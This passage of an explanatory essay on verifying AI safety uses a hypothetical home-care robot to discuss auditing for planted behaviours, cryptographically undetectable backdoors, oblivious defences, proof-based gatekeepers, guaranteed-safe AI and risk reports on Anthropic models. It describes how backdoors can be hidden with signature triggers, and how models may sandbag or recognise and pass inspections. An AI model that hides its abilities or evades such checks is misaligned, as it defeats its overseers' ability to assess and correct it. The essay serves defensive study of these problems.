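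How the researchers had planted a behaviour mattered as much as the tool. With the unfinished texts, the auditor found 86.6 per cent of the behaviours in the easiest group. In the hardest group, the average over all the tools was 22.2 per cent. If an engineer starts with even odds that a model is hiding something, and the auditor never accuses a clean model, then a search that finds nothing lowers the probability to 12 per cent when the auditor's success rate is 86.6 per cent, but only to 44 per cent when it is 22.2 per cent. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 would presumably do better, but the engineer would still have to know which group the robot resembles.

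### Why a detector needs known cases

The assumption that the auditor never reports a hidden behaviour in a model that has none is generous. All 56 models had a planted behaviour and the auditor knew it, so its success rates don't measure how often it would make that mistake.

The engineer can't build a probe without known cases. A probe for an intention to kill would require activations from robots that had that intention, and nobody has a collection of those. Activations from the models that cancelled the rescue alert in Anthropic's server-room scenario may be a poor substitute, because some of those models may have taken the scenario for fiction. A probe fitted to them might detect fiction writing instead of an intention to kill.

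The engineer could plant the intention, as Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours they studied. They warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training, because such narrow training changes a small, readable part of the network. They also found that a tool can do well on one kind of planted behaviour and badly on another. Even if a probe catches every robot the engineer has corrupted, it may be detecting the method used to corrupt them rather than the intention.

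### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even much better tools could not detect some planted behaviours. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a client who pays an outside firm to train a model. The firm adds a backdoor, a hidden rule that lets it control the model's answer by slightly changing the input.

Their first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key uses it to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. Suppose the manufacturer of the home-care robot hides a rule in its dosing software that gives a fatal dose if the small print of a prescription contains a valid signature. The software needs only the public key to check this. Anyone who tests the robot by submitting prescriptions would have to forge a signature to set off the rule. A secure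 scheme makes that practically impossible, so the corrupted software looks to the tester just like software without the rule.

An engineer who could read the code might notice that it was checking signatures. But for some methods of training, Goldwasser and colleagues show how to hide a backdoor even from someone who can see the whole model. These methods begin by drawing random numbers, and the firm substitutes numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Telling them from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. One such problem is finding a very short route between points of a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions. Another is finding a large group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a random network of people.

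Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, so the theorem is conditional. If someone found a fast way to solve them, inspectors could use it to find the backdoors. The theorem also covers only efficient inspectors, since one with unlimited time could try every possible signature.

The theorem concerns deliberate sabotage by someone who keeps a secret key. It gives no reason to think that ordinary training accidentally produces murderous robots that inspection can't detect. It also doesn't cover every kind of sabotage. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes the theorem's constructions from backdoors that attackers create by slipping bad examples into training data. The main lesson for the engineer is that a clean inspection isn't enough reason to trust a robot if they don't trust whoever trained it.

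### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An engineer may be able to remove a backdoor they can't detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that does this by never giving the model the exact input that someone wants answered.

Suppose the correct dose of a drug is always 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but the manufacturer has planted a backdoor in the dosing software that gives a fatal dose if the decimals of the weight form a secret code. For a patient who weighs 70.31864 kg, the engineer picks a random weight, say 12.90577 kg, and asks the software for the dose at that weight and at the sum of the two, 83.22441 kg. Subtracting the first dose from the second gives the right dose for the patient unless one of the weights the software received contains the code, which is very unlikely. The engineer does not learn whether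 the software has a backdoor.

This works because the engineer knew that the correct dose is proportional to weight. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can remove every backdoor from a model, without looking at its code, if the true answers are close to what they call a Fourier-heavy function. Roughly, this means that a few simple repeating patterns account for much of how the answers vary. Some medical calculations may have such a structure, but nobody knows of one for deciding when to lift a patient or whether to believe a visitor.

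### Checkers that may refuse

A proof doesn't depend on catching the robot in the act or on recognising what a murderous intention looks like. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that sorts all programs correctly into harmful and harmless, but a gatekeeper rarely needs one. Pérez-Acle works out what is enough. Let *P* be the set of all safe programs and *O* the set of programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to let in. The gatekeeper needs a set *A* such that

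*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

*A* then contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and no forbidden ones. He calls such a set a separator. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict is possible exactly when some separator is decidable. If the gatekeeper is allowed to leave some programs without a verdict, a confirmable separator is enough.

For example, if people need only programs that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognise these by reading their two instructions and refuse everything else. This becomes harder as *O* grows. If the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, *A* has to equal *P*, and no procedure can confirm every member of *P*.

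Computers already use separators. The Linux operating system lets users add small programs, called eBPF programs, to its kernel, the part with full control of the machine. Before each one runs, a verifier tries to prove that it is safe and rejects it if the proof fails. The verifier rejects some harmless programs, which programmers then rewrite in a form it can prove safe. Under another scheme, proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that it is safe. The recipient then only has to check the proof, as in the case of an AI that has to justify each change to its own code.

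The gatekeeper also turns away some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens for very small imaginary machines under the crudest possible rule, which refuses any machine containing the forbidden operation, even if the machine could never reach it. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but it turned away 28 per cent of the safe machines with three internal states and 53 per cent of those with five. More careful methods can turn away far fewer. On all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions for another simple machine, they settled 98.2 per cent of cases without a mistake.

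These figures don't carry over to a neural network with billions of learned numbers, for which there may be no useful proof. They do suggest putting the effort into a small program that a verifier can check. If the engineer can put everything that controls the drug drawer into such a program, and the network has no other way to open the drawer, the network itself can stay unproved.

Pérez-Acle also advises people who write rules to require something a program visibly does, because a finite record can establish that. Such a record can establish that a robot "reports its software version to the pharmacy before giving its first dose", but not that it "never gives a fatal dose". A robot could still report its version and then poison the patient, so the rules that are easiest to certify may be a poor substitute for the ones people care about.

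### Checking one action at a time

The engineer could also require a proof for each action instead of certifying the robot's policy. Before every dose, the robot would have to prove that the dose was within the limits for this patient. Even a robot whose policy was to kill patients couldn't give a dose without a valid proof.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, recommends this approach because of an impossibility theorem. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that, for any fixed set of axioms, there is a level of complexity above which the axioms cannot prove of any particular record that it both complies with a policy and is that complex. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant record of high complexity.

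The conclusion doesn't follow. Gregory Chaitin had already shown that the part of the statement about complexity is unprovable, whatever the policy is. But a verifier can certify that a record complies without proving that the record is complex. If the policy is that no dose may exceed 10 milligrams, the verifier finds the dose and compares it with 10, however long and irregular the rest of the record is.

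Proving that a single action is safe is easier than proving that a policy is safe, because the proof has to cover only one case instead of every case that could arise. But the proof can leave out facts that matter. If a robot gives a patient ten doses of a drug, each dose may be within the limit and the total may still be fatal, so the check has to include the doses already given. A proof that a dose matches the doctor's order also doesn't protect the patient if a relative forged the order.

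### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their scheme has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof might show that harm is impossible or that its probability stays below a stated limit.

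Critics object that neither the specification nor the world model can be good enough. People disagree about what counts as harm, and even a definition they accept may be impossible to express mathematically. Melo and colleagues, who favour provable designs, concede that the main practical difficulty in judging an AI system's outputs is defining the judge. The world model is also a problem because nobody can write equations for a household with a sick patient, a worried daughter and a cat, and a proof about a simplified home may have little bearing on a real one.

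Defenders reply that the specification can list particular events, such as giving more than a certain amount of morphine within 24 hours, without capturing everything people mean by harm. A robot that provably avoids those events is safer than one that doesn't. Defenders also point out that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. It needn't predict what visitors will type if the proof holds whatever they type. Engineers do something similar when they deliberately overestimate the loads on a bridge. Finally, the system can keep comparing the world model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler mode if they disagree, though switching may be hard while a robot is holding a patient above a bed.

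How much a proof is worth then depends on the chance that the world model is wrong:

probability of harm ≤ probability of harm if the model is right + probability that the model is wrong.

Suppose the proof limits the chance of a death to one in a billion if the model is right, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the model omits something important. The engineer can then claim only that the overall chance of a death is at most about one in 1,000. The real chance may be far lower, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to a death, but the engineer can't show that from the proof. Improving the proof's limit to one in a trillion would barely lower the overall limit.

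The replies are convincing for a narrow task with few ways to go wrong, such as releasing tablets from a drawer. They are much weaker for an agent that can talk to anyone about anything, because it can do harm by influencing people's decisions, and no one has a trustworthy model of how people decide.

### Would not and could not

A proof that the robot can't open the drawer doesn't show whether it would poison someone if it could. The engineer may accept that, because an argument that an agent could not do harm doesn't require anyone to know what the agent wants, and it holds even if the agent recognises every test of its character.

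The case for the safety of the most advanced AI systems has rested in large part on their limited capabilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly for this reason. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied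 entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

A verdict on these grounds has a short life. For a harm that the agent would have to bring about on purpose,

probability of harm = probability that it tries × probability that it succeeds if it tries.

Suppose there is one chance in 10 that the robot would try to poison a patient, but it is so clumsy at getting round the safeguards that only one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. The risk is then one in 100,000. If the next version is no more likely to try but succeeds in half of its attempts, the risk rises to one in 20. The risk was low only because the robot was clumsy, and developers are working hard to make robots more capable.

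METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Arguments that an agent is unable to do harm also assume that assessors know what it can do. An agent that sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does badly in tests, will seem less capable than it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had auditors look for models that were hiding their abilities, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that talking to the models was not enough to identify them. So an assessor who argues that an agent could not do harm may still have to show that it would not hide its abilities.

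Limits in a robot's surroundings can prevent harm for longer than limits in its abilities. A lock on the medicine drawer protects patients until the robot learns to open it, but if the drawer never holds enough medicine to kill anyone, the robot's skill with locks doesn't matter. The robot might still save up tablets for a month, so someone has to count them, and it could also injure a patient with its strong arms. But these are specific problems that the engineer can work on without knowing what the robot wants.

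### Putting the evidence together

A safety case combines such evidence into one argument. It should begin with a claim precise enough to be false, one that states the act, the conditions, the period and the error rate. The engineer might write: "The probability that a robot gives a fatal dose within a year is at most one in a million, provided it works in a private home with one patient, runs the present software and has no more than a day's medicine in the drawer." Ten thousand robots that met this standard would cause at most one such death per century on average. The claim doesn't cover other acts, such as smothering the patient, and it no longer applies once the manufacturer changes the software.

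Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk, even over months. Outsiders can at least find the weak steps in an argument if it is set out. METR (2026), for example, concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim about the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research.

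Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed, shows how such an argument fits together. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Another of its main claims is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this last claim. Experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Knowledge of how these models were trained and knowledge of training processes designed to produce bad behaviour each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

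Multiplying the strengths of such arguments is justified only if they are independent. Suppose a dangerous robot has a 10 per cent chance of passing each of four checks and a safe robot always passes. If the checks are independent, a dangerous robot passes all four once in 10,000 times. If a robot passed all four, someone who began with odds of 1 to 999 that it was dangerous would end with odds of about 1 to 10 million.

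Now suppose that 5 per cent of dangerous robots can recognise and pass any kind of inspection. The average chance of passing each check may still be 10 per cent, but at least one dangerous robot in 20 passes all four. The final odds are then no better than about 1 to 20,000, which is 500 times worse, and a hundred more checks of the same kind wouldn't get them past that limit.

Anthropic's four arguments could share a weakness like this. If Claude models could hide misalignment from the company's assessments, the earlier models' good record and the current models' good results could both be misleading for the same reason. The report lists unexpectedly common evaluation awareness among its limitations. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which would be little help if Claude were misaligned.

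The engineer should therefore look for evidence that would fail for different reasons. A drawer that never holds a lethal dose works just as well against robots that can fool every inspector. If it would prevent nine in ten poisonings by those robots, it cuts the remaining risk of poisoning to a tenth, which another hundred inspections could not do.
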